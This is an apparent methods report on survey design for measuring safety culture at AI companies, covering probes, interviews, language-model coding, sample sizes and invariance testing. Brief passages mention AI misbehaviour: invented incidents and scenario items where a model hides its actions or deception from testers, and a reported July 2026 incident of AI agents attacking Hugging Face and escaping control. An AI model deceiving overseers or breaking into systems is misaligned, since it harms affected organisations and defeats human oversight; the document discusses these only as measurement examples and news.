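A written probe, like an interviewer's, can come straight after the item or at the end of the survey. An immediate probe can affect later answers, but by the end, respondents' memory of the item has faded. Hadler tested the timing of probes in an experiment with three questions about quality of life. Respondents who got their probes later took longer to recall the survey question, and for one of the three probes they were less likely to give an interpretable answer. Those given late open probes, but not late closed ones, were also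 more likely to draw on the questions that had come in between.

A safety culture survey would be seriously misleading if employees drew on later questions when reporting how they had read an earlier one. If a later page asks about tests for deceptive models, an employee who was thinking of content filters at Item A may sincerely report at the end that she had deceptive models in mind. The misalignment reading would then look more common than it was.

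One solution is to probe each person about only one item, chosen at random, on the page right after it. With 300 respondents, each of Items A to C gets about 100 probe answers. The designers can also check whether a probe on Item A affects answers to Item B by comparing the Item B scores of people who had just answered that probe with those of people who hadn't. If the scores differ clearly, the main results should use only the Item B scores of people who hadn't answered the probe.

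### How typed answers compare with interviews

Lenzner and Neuert (2017), in *Pretesting Survey Questions Via Web Probing*, put the same four German questions about citizenship and national identity to 20 people in face-to-face interviews and 508 in a web survey. Both methods led to the same rewording of each question. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the same two researchers analysed both sets of answers and one analysis could have influenced the other. The two methods agreed less closely on the share of people who had each problem with the questions.

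| Problem | Interviews (20 people) | Web (508 people) |
|---|---|---|
| "Civil disobedience" is unfamiliar | 30% | 5% |
| "Civil disobedience" suggests violence | 15% | 12% |
| "National elections" includes other elections | 55% | 53% |
| No link seen between Germans admitting their country's shortcomings and a better world | 45% | 27% |
| The link ignored, and only the shortcomings judged | 10% | 21% |

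With only 20 interviews, chance could account for every gap except the first. Six of the 20 interviewees found "civil disobedience" unfamiliar, which is compatible with a true share between 12% and 54%, well above the 5% among web respondents. Lenzner and Neuert suspect that interviewees often said they weren't sure of the term before explaining what it probably meant, while web respondents, who had nowhere to say this, gave their best guess. Web probes may therefore undercount staff who hesitate over "safety" before settling on a meaning.

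Typed answers are also worse than interview answers. On average, 14% of the web respondents' probe answers were unusable because people skipped the question, wrote something too short or unintelligible, or copied a definition from the internet. Nearly all the interviewees gave usable answers. One interviewee connected "citizen of the world" with living in a multicultural society, which none of the 508 web respondents did, so interviews are still useful even with the larger web sample.

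The study also shows that misreadings can affect scores. People who were thinking mainly of local elections attached more importance to letting long-term foreign residents vote than people who were thinking of national ones. A company can run the same check by comparing the Item A scores of employees on the same team who read the item differently.

### The Response-Process-Evaluation method

Web probing alone doesn't tell designers when a reworded question is good enough. Melissa Wolf and Ann Taves developed the Response-Process-Evaluation method to fill this gap. The journal article on it, *The Response-Process-Evaluation Method*, attributes the neglect of evidence about how people interpret questions partly to the lack of clear guidelines for retesting revised items. Wolf's doctoral dissertation, *Validity and Validation* (2022), gives the procedure in detail.

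1. The designers write down what the item should mean and whom it is for.
2. They write probes. Wolf's usual set asked people to answer the item, explain its key term, restate the whole item in their own words, and describe the experience behind their answer. People who had answered "no" made up an example instead.
3. Five people answer the probes.
4. At least two coders separately read everything each person wrote and choose one of five verdicts: understood, likely understood, likely not understood, not understood, or not enough information. They then meet and agree on one.
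5. If people misread the item, the designers reword it and test it on five new people. If people read it correctly, another five get the same wording.
6. This continues until 20 people have evaluated the final wording. The designers accept it if coders judged that at least 80% understood or likely understood it, leaving out anyone who gave too little information.
7. The designers publish a report on the item, with its intended meaning, the population, the percentage who understood it and the common misreadings.

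Wolf's example comes from a survey of unusual experiences. The first version of one item asked whether people had had an experience of love or compassion that stood out from others. One woman defined both words well but explained her "yes" by saying she had intense feelings of love all the time. The coders decided she had not understood, because she had no particular experience in mind. They also disagreed so often that the team wrote down the intended meaning, which it had not done at the start, and split the item in two. With the second version, on compassion alone, some people described compassion they had received, such as from a homeowner who rented them a house without checking their credit. The sixth version asked for a specific occasion on which they had felt compassion for the suffering of others, and 19 of the 20 people who evaluated it understood it. Wolf estimates that about a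 quarter of respondents would have misread the second version.

The woman's answer shows why the coders need to read all of a person's replies together. An employee may define safety as "preventing catastrophe from advanced AI," which is the intended reading. But when asked what she based her score for Item A on, she may describe a delay over missing slurs in the Portuguese filter, which doesn't fit that reading.

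Wolf calls the figures of 20 people and 80% tentative. They come from the team's experience that answers beyond the first 20 or so added little, and results from 20 people depend heavily on chance. An item that only 70% of the workforce understands has a 24% chance of passing, since 16 or more of the 20 people asked might happen to be among those who understand it. If the designers tried three such versions on 20 people each, the chance that at least one passed would be 56%. *Making sense of the extraordinary*, a later study that used the method, sensibly describes an item that reaches 80% as "provisionally validated".

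A company that wants to compare teams may not have enough people in each team to test its questions. Wolf advises repeating the whole process in each culture being compared. *The Inventory of Nonordinary Experiences (INOE)* (Taves, Ihm and colleagues, 2023) did this for its survey's main items, with 1,080 Americans and 1,144 Indians. Some items taken from other surveys failed validation, which suggests that those surveys pick up a wider range of experiences than their designers intend. If an AI company treated its teams the same way, it would need 20 new participants from each team for the final wording alone. An item that took six versions, as the compassion item did, would need at least 45 people, more than an alignment team of eight could supply.

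A company can still use the method with a mixed group of 20 to remove the worst wordings. It should then check who misread the final version. If the four people who misread it all work in sales, the item may be good enough for a company-wide score, but it isn't suitable for comparing sales with research.

### Sorting incidents

A quicker check is to show staff ten short descriptions of incidents and ask which they would call safety issues. Their choices show what they count as safety without requiring them to define the term or describe anything confidential. There are also no written answers to type or code.

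The most useful incidents fit one reading and no other. The four below are invented, as are the three employees' marks.

| Incident | Reading that covers it | Support agent | Infrastructure engineer | Alignment researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for a birthday poem, the chatbot adds a joke that insults a religion. | Content moderation | Yes | No | Yes |
| After an update, the assistant adds up customers' invoices wrongly for two hours. | Reliability | No | Yes | Yes |
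| A gang uses the translation tool, which works as designed, to send polite letters that cheat pensioners. | Misuse | No | No | Yes |
| In an internal test, a model hides from its supervisors that it ignored an instruction. | Misalignment | No | No | Yes |

The support agent and the engineer each have one narrow reading. The researcher accepts all four readings, so her answer to Item A could be based on any of them. She may well have been thinking of deceptive models, but the sorting task can't confirm that.

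The remaining six incidents could include a stolen laptop (security), a loan model that rejects one ethnic group more often than another (fairness) and a manager who mocks a colleague for questioning a launch (psychological safety). Two could be hard cases that fit several meanings of "safety", such as the chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a drug. The last should be one that nobody would call a safety issue, perhaps a misspelt name on a marketing page, to catch people who tick everything.

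Analysts have to look at all of each person's answers as well as the totals. Suppose that 90 of 100 employees mark the model that hid its disobedience, but only 15 mark it and none of the other three cases in the table. Nearly everyone agrees that misalignment is a safety issue, but if the survey uses "safety" to mean only misalignment, just 15 people read the word as intended.

The sorting task has to come after Items A to C, because seeing the ten incidents first would give respondents a broader definition of safety. People recognise more than they think of unprompted, so the task shows the limits of what they would accept as safety, while the open probe gives a better idea of what they had in mind. Anyone who uses these incidents should first try them on a few colleagues, who may notice that one of them is ambiguous.

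### What response times can show

Survey software can record how long each page stays open. At a typical reading speed of about four words a second, the eleven words of Item A take nearly three seconds, so someone who answers in one second hasn't read them. Their score doesn't measure their view of safety in any sense of the word, and the analyst can check whether the results change without such answers. Padilla and Benítez describe how response times helped the developers of the Massachusetts adult education tests reject the possibilities that people were guessing without reading the questions, weren't making a serious effort or didn't have enough time.

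Slow answers are much less informative than fast ones. A respondent who takes 20 seconds over Item A may be recalling five launches, puzzling over the word "sacrificed", or replying to a colleague. Hadler notes that longer times can indicate either greater motivation or greater burden, and for probes she separates the time before the first click or keystroke from the time spent answering. Neither time shows how someone read the question, since an engineer who remembers an outage and a researcher who remembers a deceptive model could both take eight seconds.

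Response times are more useful for comparing two wordings of a question. If a random half of the staff gets a version of Item A that spells out the danger, and they take far longer to answer than the extra words would explain, the new wording may be hard to understand. The comparison should use median times, because people who leave the page open over lunch would inflate the average.

### Language models as interviewers and coders

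Two coders would each need about 17 hours to classify a thousand typed answers at a minute per answer. Language models can do the work in minutes, and some evidence suggests they do it well. In *Do AIs know what the most important issue is?*, Mellon, Bailey and colleagues (2024) had models sort British voters' answers about the country's most important issue into 50 categories. The best model, Claude 1.3, matched the original human coder on 93.9% of answers, compared with 94.7% for a second human coder. Today's models are far more capable. But a voter's answer of "immigration" is easier to classify than an engineer's answer of "the agent thing in July", which could refer to a broken shut-off or a model out of control.

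A model can code most answers correctly and still badly overestimate a rare category. Suppose 50 of 1,000 employees take "safety" to be about misalignment, and a model finds all 50 but wrongly adds 3% of the other 950. It codes more than 97% of the answers correctly, but it puts nearly 8% of employees in that category when the true share is 5%. Two people should therefore code a random sample by hand, including plenty of answers that the model put in the rare categories. The company should use the model's counts only if, in each category, the model agrees with the two coders about as often as they agree with each other. The model also needs the designers' note on the intended reading, or it will fall back on whatever "safety" meant in its training data.

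Models can also ask follow-up questions that a fixed web probe can't. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025) reports a web experiment with 1,800 people in which chatbots asked respondents to elaborate and coded their answers during the conversation. The answers were more detailed and informative than in an ordinary survey, though respondents enjoyed the experience slightly less. The live coding was only moderately accurate, partly because people tended to agree with what the chatbot suggested. If an AI company's chatbot asked "So you were thinking of catastrophic risks?", it would make the same mistake as a human interviewer who asks a leading question, and would repeat it with every employee.

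Staff may also worry that their employer can read the conversation, particularly if the chatbot is the company's own product. Using an outside company's model would send descriptions of unreleased work to a competitor. A small model that an independent researcher runs on a separate computer avoids both problems, and coding short answers probably doesn't need a frontier system. Staff at an AI company could also easily have a model write their answers, much as some of the German respondents copied definitions from the web. A probe that asks which event came to mind is harder to delegate than one that asks what safety means.

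### How many answers each team needs

If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen respondents have a certain reading, the margin of error around that share (for 95% confidence) is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If 50 out of 100 answers show a particular reading of a question, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 100), or about 10 percentage points either way. To halve the margin, the company needs 400 answers.

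Comparing two teams takes more people than most designers expect. Suppose 40% of one team and 20% of another have the content moderation reading. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% risk of reporting one where none exists (5% significance). The number needed in each team is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8)]² / (0.4 − 0.2)²

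where 0.3 is the average of the two shares. The result is 81.2, so each team must supply 82 usable answers. If 14% of probe answers are useless, as in the German study, 96 people in each team have to respond. If staff complete the survey at the rate of Lenzner and Neuert's web panel, where 508 of the 897 people invited finished, the company has to invite about 170 people per team.

Few safety teams are that large. Glass.ai counted an average of 93 full-time safety staff per developer at the four developers it covered, and they work in several teams. With 20 usable answers from each of two teams, the test would reliably detect only a very large gap, roughly 20% versus 63%.

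The margin-of-error formulas assume a sample from a much larger group, so they overstate the margin when nearly the whole team answers. If all 15 members of a team answer and nine have the misalignment reading, the share is 60%, with no margin of error from sampling. The company still needs a margin if it wants to know whether the team's kind of work produces that reading, because a few new hires could change the figure by next year. People who don't answer are a more serious problem. Suppose 30 members of a team of 40 respond and 15 of them have the misalignment reading. The share for the whole team could be anywhere from 38% to 63%, depending on how the other ten read the question. Employees who are afraid to describe a dangerous model are more likely to be among those ten.

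A company can get larger samples by combining teams with similar work, such as customer support and content policy, or infrastructure and product engineering. It has to choose the groups before it sees the answers, since someone who tries enough combinations will find a difference by chance. Comparing five groups in pairs takes ten tests, and at 5% significance these would produce an average of one false alarm every two surveys even if the groups were identical. Grouping doesn't help much when the question is about one small team, such as an alignment team of eight, so the designers may as well interview all eight people.

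## How different readings distort comparisons between teams and companies

When two groups of employees take "safety" to mean different things, their average scores can differ even if their organisations handle every danger equally well. Analysts can calculate the size of this effect if they know how common each reading is in each group. Written probes in the survey provide this information by showing whether an interpretation is more common in some subgroups than in others (Scanlon, 2017).

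### Two companies with the same culture

In a hypothetical example, employees at Company One and Company Two rate Item A ("Safety is never sacrificed to get a launch out on time") on the scale from 1 to 5. People who read "safety" as content moderation average 4.2 at each company, because both companies have delayed launches until the filters worked. People who read it as preventing misalignment average 2.8 at each, because both have shortened tests for dangerous behaviour to meet a launch date. The averages for the reliability and misuse readings also match between the companies, which differ only in how many people have each reading.

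| Reading | Average score at both companies | Share of staff, Company One | Share of staff, Company Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | 4.2 | 50% | 10% |
| Reliability | 3.8 | 20% | 20% |
| Misuse | 3.6 | 20% | 20% |
| Misalignment | 2.8 | 10% | 50% |

The company averages are

Company One: 0.5 × 4.2 + 0.2 × 3.8 + 0.2 × 3.6 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 3.86

Company Two: 0.1 × 4.2 + 0.2 × 3.8 + 0.2 × 3.6 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 3.30

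A board that saw this gap of 0.56 would probably ask what had gone wrong at Company Two, even though launches work the same way at both companies.

Now suppose that Company Two gives its testers the power to delay any launch, and its scores rise by 0.3 under every reading, to 4.5, 4.1, 3.9 and 3.1. Its average becomes 3.60. It now scores higher than Company One under every reading, but its average is still 0.26 lower, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. If Company One's scores stayed the same, Company Two would have to improve by a total of more than 0.56 under every reading to overtake it.

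How employees read "safety" may itself be part of a company's culture. A company where half the staff think of misaligned systems when they hear the word may well be more alert to that danger than a company where a tenth do. If so, the averages are a worse guide to culture, since Company Two scores lower because more of its people are thinking about the danger that both companies handle worst. An analyst who finds the readings informative should report the share of staff who hold each one as a separate result.

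A compulsory course on content filters in the week before the survey might also raise a company's score. For every 10% of staff who switch from the misalignment reading to the content moderation reading, the average score rises by 0.1 × (4.2 − 2.8) = 0.14.

### Splitting a gap into two parts

Arithmetic can split the score gap between two companies into a part that comes from how common each reading is and a part that comes from scores within each reading. Here *p* is the share of a company's respondents who have a certain reading, and *m* is their average score. The numbers 1 and 2 mark the company, and Σ is the sum over the four readings.

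gap = Σ (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × (*m*₁ + *m*₂)/2 + Σ (*m*₁ − *m*₂) × (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2

The first sum multiplies each difference in shares by the two companies' average score for that reading. The second multiplies each difference in scores by the companies' average share for that reading. Together the two sums equal the gap between the company averages, because multiplying out the brackets cancels everything except Σ *p*₁*m*₁ − Σ *p*₂*m*₂.

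Here is the calculation for Company One and the improved Company Two.

| Reading | Part due to readings | Part due to scores within readings |
|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | 0.4 × 4.35 = 1.74 | −0.3 × 0.3 = −0.09 |
| Reliability | 0 × 3.95 = 0 | −0.3 × 0.2 = −0.06 |
| Misuse | 0 × 3.75 = 0 | −0.3 × 0.2 = −0.06 |
| Misalignment | −0.4 × 2.95 = −1.18 | −0.3 × 0.3 = −0.09 |
| Total | 0.56 | −0.30 |

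Differences in how employees read "safety" put Company One ahead by 0.56, and differences in their scores put Company Two ahead by 0.30, so the visible gap is 0.26 in Company One's favor. Only the totals in the bottom row mean much, because the 1.74 and the −1.18 depend on where the answer scale starts. Both would change if the analyst numbered the options from 0 to 4.

Averaging the two companies' shares is a reasonable way to set the weights, but other weights can split the gap differently. Suppose that Company Two had instead improved by 0.6 under the misalignment reading and not at all under the others. Its average would still be 3.60 and the gap 0.26, but the formula would attribute 0.44 to readings and −0.18 to scores. Only a tenth of Company One's staff have the misalignment reading, so the improvement would count for 0.06 if the analyst used Company One's shares as weights, and 0.30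 with Company Two's. Analysts should therefore publish the scores for each reading alongside the totals, because different improvements can produce the same average.

### People choose their own reading

How people read "safety" depends on their work, history and opinions, so those who share a reading at Company One may be quite unlike those who share it at Company Two. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats readings as randomly assigned.

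Suppose that professional moderators who read "safety" as content moderation average 3.8 at both companies, because they know which slurs got through, and that everyone else with this reading averages 4.4. In a sample of 100 from Company One, 50 people have this reading, of whom 10 are moderators and 40 are salespeople or recruiters, and their average is 4.28. In a sample of 100 from Company Two, 10 people have it, all moderators, and their average is 3.8. The formula would count the 0.48 gap as a difference in scores and, with an average share of 0.3, add 0.14 to Company One's lead. But moderators gave the same answers at both companies, and so did the other people with this reading.

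For the same reason, the 0.56 is not a forecast of what would happen if everyone had the same reading. Nobody knows how Company Two's alignment researchers would have scored Item A if they had been thinking of filters. They might have given it 4.2 like the others, or 3 if they distrust management in general.

An analyst can compare people with the same reading and the same kind of job, but the groups soon become small. With 100 respondents at each company, only ten at Company One have the misalignment reading. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1, the average of those ten has a margin of error of about 0.6 either way, twice the size of Company Two's improvement. The part due to readings, 0.56, has a margin of only about 0.13 with 100 coded answers from each company, treating the scores as exact.

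### Two teams in one company

Differences in readings are probably larger between teams than between companies, because a team's members do similar work. Suppose that 80% of a customer support team read "safety" as content moderation and 20% as reliability, while 80% of a research team read it as misalignment and 20% as misuse. With the scores from the first table, support averages 4.12 and research 2.96, even though both teams work for the same executives and are describing the same launches. A manager who saw the gap of 1.16 might send a consultant to improve the research team's morale and miss the useful finding, which is that the company shortens its tests for dangerous behaviour.

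The formula can't split the gap here, because the two teams have no reading in common. It requires the average score that support staff give under the misalignment reading, and none of them use that reading. Substituting the company-wide figure of 2.8 would assume, without evidence, that support staff would see the company's record as the researchers do, though most of them have probably never seen one of those tests.

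A large gap between two teams' scores is still a good reason to ask what each team understood "safety" to mean. The gap becomes misleading when a dashboard shows the scores in red and green without indicating that the teams understood the word differently.

### One company over time

A company that surveys the same staff every year avoids some of these problems, because most people keep their jobs and probably continue to read "safety" the same way. But their readings can change. In *Measurement Invariance*, Meitinger, Davidov and colleagues (2020) tell researchers to check that repeated surveys measure a construct in the same way before drawing conclusions from them, as they would before comparing countries.

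The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 may have changed how employees at several AI companies read "safety". Some who used to think of filters or crashes may now think of systems that escape control. The Irish Times reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do after the incident, and that workers later urged executives to pause development. But nobody has published a measurement of how staff read the word before and after July, so the change remains a guess.

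If the guess is right, it could affect scores considerably. Suppose that Company One had the readings in the first table in spring, and that by autumn the shares were 30% content moderation, 15% reliability, 20% misuse and 35% misalignment. With the same scores under each reading, the average falls from 3.86 to 3.53. Executives would see a decline in safety culture even though employees judged each danger as before. If reforms after the incident had also raised scores by 0.3 under every reading, the average would be 3.83, and the reforms would appear to have had almost no effect.

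The incident may also have lowered the score of an infrastructure engineer who already read "safety" as reliability and concluded that a shut-off doesn't work. Other staff may now take the word to mean computer security, since the agents broke into another company. The timing of any change is also uncertain. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said the Hugging Face attack had increased his concern but described the change as "mostly a gradual emotional thing". A company that compared its surveys from before and after July would attribute all of that gradual change to one event.

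A company can check the hypothesis properly only if it included the same written probe in both surveys. It can then use the same formula, with spring and autumn in place of the two companies. A company without an earlier probe could code the free-text comments from old surveys, if it kept them, although people who write comments are rarely typical. Asking staff in November what they understood by "safety" in May would be close to useless.

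### What statistical tests check

Survey researchers have standard tests for items that work differently in different groups. These tests need only the scores, so a company can run them on completed surveys. An item has measurement invariance if it relates to the construct in the same way in every group, and differential item functioning if people with the same level of the construct answer it differently because of their group.

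Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, give an equation for one item with two possible answers. For Item A, the answers could be "agree" (a 4 or 5) and anything else. If *P* is the probability that a respondent agrees, then

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* × *θ* + *d* + *δ*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of agreeing. On the right, *θ* (theta) is the respondent's level of the construct, here how good they think the safety culture is. *a* is how strongly agreement depends on *θ*, and *d* is how easy the item is to agree with. The last term, *δ* (delta), is an extra amount for one group, such as the research team. It is zero for the reference group, and also for the other group if the item is invariant.

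Suppose that *a* is 1, *d* is 0.85 and *δ* is −1.25 for researchers. At *θ* = 0, a support agent has a 70% chance of agreeing with Item A, and a researcher with the same opinion of the culture has a 40% chance. At *θ* = 1, the chances are 86% and 65%. The gap is smaller in percentage points but is still 1.25 in log odds. Specialists call this constant gap in log odds uniform differential item functioning. The value of *a* can also differ between groups. If support staff think of filters when they answer Item A, while the other items measure how the company handles dangerous models, their agreement may hardly rise with *θ*. For a five-point scale, Wallin and Huang use similar equations for the chance of choosing at least 2, at least 3 and so on.

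Nobody can observe *θ*, so the analyst has to estimate it from the other items. One method, Mantel-Haenszel, sorts respondents into bands by their total score and compares the groups within each band. If 70% of support staff and 40% of researchers in every band agree with Item A, the odds of agreeing differ by a factor of 3.5, and the item has differential item functioning. A lower average among researchers would not show this by itself, because researchers may really have seen worse. The method is also hard to use with small teams, because detecting a difference between 70% and 40% takes about 42 people in each group by the formula for comparing two shares, even if they all belong to one band.

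Researchers who test a whole questionnaire usually check three levels of invariance. At the configural level, the same items go together in every group. At the metric level, *a* is also the same, and at the scalar level *d* is too. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) applied these tests to a survey of people who do small online jobs in different countries. Full scalar invariance failed because in some countries several items were easier or harder to agree with than workers' motivation would explain. The paper therefore advises against comparing plain averages of the answers and recommends averages from a statistical model that lets those items differ between countries.

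*The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) finds that psychology studies rarely test for measurement invariance and report the tests poorly, and that researchers who do check often find violations. An AI company that ran these tests on its safety culture survey would be doing more than most academic studies do.

### When every item shifts together

These tests work well if the research team misreads only one item out of ten, because the other nine show what the researchers think of the culture and Item A doesn't fit with them. They work badly if the team misreads the word "safety" itself, because the word is probably in most of the items.

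Suppose that Items A, B and C are the whole survey, that *a* is 1 for each, and that the researchers' reading of "safety" lowers all three by the same amount, so that *δ* is −0.8 each time. For every item, the equation then reads

*θ* + *d* − 0.8 = (*θ* − 0.8) + *d*

On the left side, researchers have the same opinion of the culture as everyone else but read the items differently. On the right side, they read the items the same way, but their opinion of the culture is 0.8 lower. Both sides predict exactly the same answers, so more data can't show which is correct. An ordinary invariance test will indicate that all three items are fine and that the research team has a worse safety culture.

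To separate a real difference between groups from a difference in how they read the items, an analyst needs an anchor, which is an item known to work the same way in both groups. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items whose true values of *δ*, the difference in how an item works between the groups, are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If the analyst chooses the fifth item as the anchor, the values become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0. The first three items then wrongly appear to work differently between the groups, the fifth appears to work the same way, and the group's estimated level of the construct is too high by 0.8.

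When nobody knows which items are sound, some methods assume that most of them are. One method makes the values of *δ* as small as possible in total, which in the simplest model sets the middle value to zero. This works for Wallin and Huang's five items, where the middle value is already 0. But suppose a safety culture survey has four items that use the word "safety" and have a *δ* of −0.8, and a fifth, "People here report their own mistakes", that has a *δ* of 0. The middle value is then −0.8. The method sets it to zero, wrongly treats the four "safety" items as sound and flags the fifth, so an analyst who trusted the software would delete the only item that both teams understood in the same way.

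Real shifts won't be exactly equal, but the differences between them may be too small to detect. If *δ* is −1.0 for Item A, −0.6 for Item B and −0.8 for Item C, the method absorbs the shared −0.8 and leaves −0.2, 0.2 and 0, which a test on a few hundred people would probably miss. Wallin and Huang also warn that small effects in the same direction add up. If researchers are six percentage points less likely to agree with each of ten items than other staff with the same opinion, they will agree with 0.6 fewer items on average, even if none of the ten differences is statistically significant.

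A survey therefore needs some anchor items that describe the same conduct without using the word "safety", and the designers need evidence from interviews or probes that every team understands them alike. The anchors must also measure safety culture, since an item about the canteen could be clear to everyone without measuring how the company handles danger. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) tested the use of anchors on simulated data, in which the researchers knew the true difference between two groups. Plain averages of the answers misstated the difference when some items were faulty, especially on scales with few answer options. A model with four sound items as anchors consistently recovered the true difference. But the researchers gave the model four items they knew were sound, and an AI company would have to find out which of its items are.

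A failed invariance test doesn't prove that groups read the questions differently. *Against the mainstream* argues that groups with very different averages on a scale with fixed ends will fail these tests for purely arithmetical reasons. If almost everyone in a support team chooses 5, their answers barely vary, so the relationships between items will look different from those in a team whose answers range from 1 to 4. The article defends an index of people's values by showing that it explains and predicts what it should despite failing the tests. Other researchers have disputed the argument in published replies. Even if the argument is right, the makers of a safety culture survey can't use the same defence for questions about catastrophic risk, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to check predictions against.

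People on the same team can also read "safety" differently, so comparing teams may be the wrong test. Wallin and Huang describe models that sort respondents into hidden groups by their pattern of answers, without using their jobs. These groups sometimes correspond only weakly to recorded characteristics such as gender. In principle, one hidden group could be the people who take "safety" to mean filters. But the model can't label the groups, so people who always choose the middle option could be mistaken for a group that shares a reading. A company that has asked a written probe already knows each person's reading and can use it to define the groups in an ordinary test, though that test will still need an anchor.

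### Using interviews to explain the statistics

*Obtaining Validity Evidence by Cognitive Interviewing to Interpret Psychometric Results* (Padilla, Benítez and Castillo, 2013) combined cognitive interviews with psychometric results for the Spanish family support scale that Padilla and Benítez later discussed. The scale has five items, such as "Important decisions are made by all of you together in home", and three answer options. Benítez Baena's doctoral thesis, *Utilidad de los métodos de pretest cognitivo para optimizar la calidad* (2012), includes a draft of the paper with detailed results.

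The researchers first compared answers to a national health survey from 10,042 people who lived alone and 16,371 who lived with others. People living alone reported less support on all five items, and their answers were more consistent across the items. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.83 for people living alone and 0.68 for the rest. An item about discussing problems at home fitted poorly with the other four, especially among people who lived with others.

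They then interviewed 21 people, nine of whom lived alone. Asked about joint decisions at home, six of the nine described a home they had left, and the other three said they decided for themselves. Most of those who shared a home described decisions with the people they lived with. When asked what counted as help, people living alone mentioned money as well as emotional support, while those who shared a home mostly mentioned emotional support.

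Padilla and colleagues conclude that people living alone interpreted the items in more varied ways, which made their answers vary more and raised the group's reliability statistics. So the scale looked most reliable in the group whose readings were most mixed. The same could easily happen at an AI company. If people who take "safety" to mean filters choose 4 or 5 on Items A, B and C, and people who think of misaligned systems choose 2 or 3 on all three, answers to the three items will correlate strongly. Alpha will be high partly because people disagree about what "safety" means.

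The interviews came after the statistical analysis, and explaining a result is easier than predicting one. The lower alpha could also simply reflect answers bunched at one end of the scale, which tend to reduce alpha. Most people who lived with others chose the highest option on most items, with averages of up to 1.97 out of 2. The interviews focused on help, decisions and who counts as family, so they do little to explain why the item about problems at home fits badly. The draft leaves tests of differential item functioning for later research.

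In a later study, Benítez and Padilla compared how American and Spanish students arrived at their answers to the questionnaire for PISA, the international school survey, to look for the causes of differential item functioning. One student disagreed with "I will use science in many ways when I am an adult". The student took this to mean having a scientific career or using science every day, didn't want such a career, and thought that everyday tasks such as measuring were too easy to need any science. Statistics could show that students in one country agree with an item less often than expected, but not that this reasoning was behind an answer.

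*Necessary but Insufficient* (2017) uses written probes in the same way. Earlier tests had found that scores for patriotism and nationalism could not be compared between countries, and the study combined new tests with online probes to find out why. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* goes further and treats a failed test as a question about causes, which researchers can diagram and include in their analysis. For Item A, the simplest diagram has an arrow from a person's job to their reading of the item, and one from that reading to their score. Another arrow runs directly from job to score, because a researcher and a recruiter see different things at work.

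A company that wants to combine the methods could run the tests first and then interview people from each group about any item they flag. It should also ask about a few unflagged items, because the tests will flag nothing if different readings of "safety" have shifted every item by a similar amount. *What Cognitive Interviews Tell Us about Bias in Cross-cultural Research* (Benítez Baena, Padilla and colleagues, 2018) shows that interviews can provide evidence about bias in a whole construct as well as in single items.

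### Which comparisons survive

Some comparisons remain usable even if nobody changes the wording.

| Comparison | What it needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One team in two successive years | Similar readings in both years, and mostly the same members | Sound |
| Alignment teams at two companies | Probes or interviews that show the same reading in both | Sound if nearly everyone answers |
| Everyone with the misalignment reading at two companies | Similar jobs among them | Useful but weak, because the numbers are small |
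| Support and research in one company | Enough people in each team with the same readings | Usually unsound |
| Two companies' overall averages | Similar shares of each reading, or a very large gap | Usually unsound |

The size of the gap that different readings alone could produce depends on the scores for each reading. In the invented example, the highest score is 4.2 and the lowest is 2.8, so the gap could be at most 1.4, and only if everybody at one company thought of filters and everybody at the other thought of misaligned systems. If the probes show that the shares differ by only ten percentage points, the limit is a tenth of that, or 0.14, and a gap of 0.5 would mostly reflect something else. That other cause could still be a difference in which employees have each reading, as with the moderators and the salespeople.

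If an auditor has probes from both companies but must publish a single comparison, the best choice is to compare the scores of people with the intended reading and report how many people gave them. For the misalignment reading, the scores would be 2.8 at Company One and 3.1 at the improved Company Two, which puts the companies in the right order. The auditor should add that Company One's score comes from a tenth of its staff.

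Journalists and job applicants who see only the published averages can't work out how much of a gap between companies could come from different readings of "safety". They can't tell from 3.86 and 3.60 that the second company is the better one. A company that publishes its average should also publish the share of respondents with each reading and their scores, leaving out any group small enough that its members could be identified.

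## Rewriting the questions and deciding whether the evidence is enough

A company whose staff interpret "safety" in several ways can publish those interpretations next to the scores, or it can change the questions to reduce the differences. Survey designers can change a question in four main ways: define the word at the top of the survey, split the item into one part for each interpretation, name an event instead of using the word, or add short scenarios that everyone rates. The table shows Item A ("Safety is never sacrificed to get a launch out on time", 11 words) rewritten each way for a company that wants to know how it handles the danger from misaligned systems.

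| Repair | Item A rewritten | Words to read |
|---|---|---|
| Define the word | "In this survey, 'safety' means preventing catastrophe from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend." Item A follows unchanged. | 29 |
| Split the item | "Work on each of the following is never sacrificed to get a launch out on time: (a) keeping offensive, illegal or harmful content out of what our models produce; (b) making our products work correctly; (c) stopping people from using our models to do harm; (d) preventing catastrophe from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend." | 55 |
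| Name an event | "In the past 12 months, a model went into use, inside or outside the company, before staff had finished investigating signs that it was deceiving its testers." (Yes, no, don't know) | 27 |
| Add scenarios | "Testers at Company K find that a new model hides some of its actions from them. The company releases it on the planned date anyway." "Testers at Company L find the same. The company delays the release by a week, then goes ahead with half of their tests unfinished." "Testers at Company M find the same. The company holds the release until they have found and fixed the cause." Staff rate Item A for each company, then for their own. | 80 |

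### Whether anyone reads a definition

Adding a definition takes the least work, since one sentence covers the whole survey and the items keep their old wording. But it only works for people who read it. Frederick Conrad and colleagues found in *Use and Non-use of Clarification Features in Web Surveys* (2006) that few respondents asked for definitions, and fewer still when asking took extra clicks. When Mirta Galesic and colleagues tracked respondents' eyes for *Eye-Tracking Data* (2008), people were reluctant to read definitions that were one click away. More people will see a definition printed above the first item, but by the thirtieth item many may have gone back to using "safety" as they do at work.

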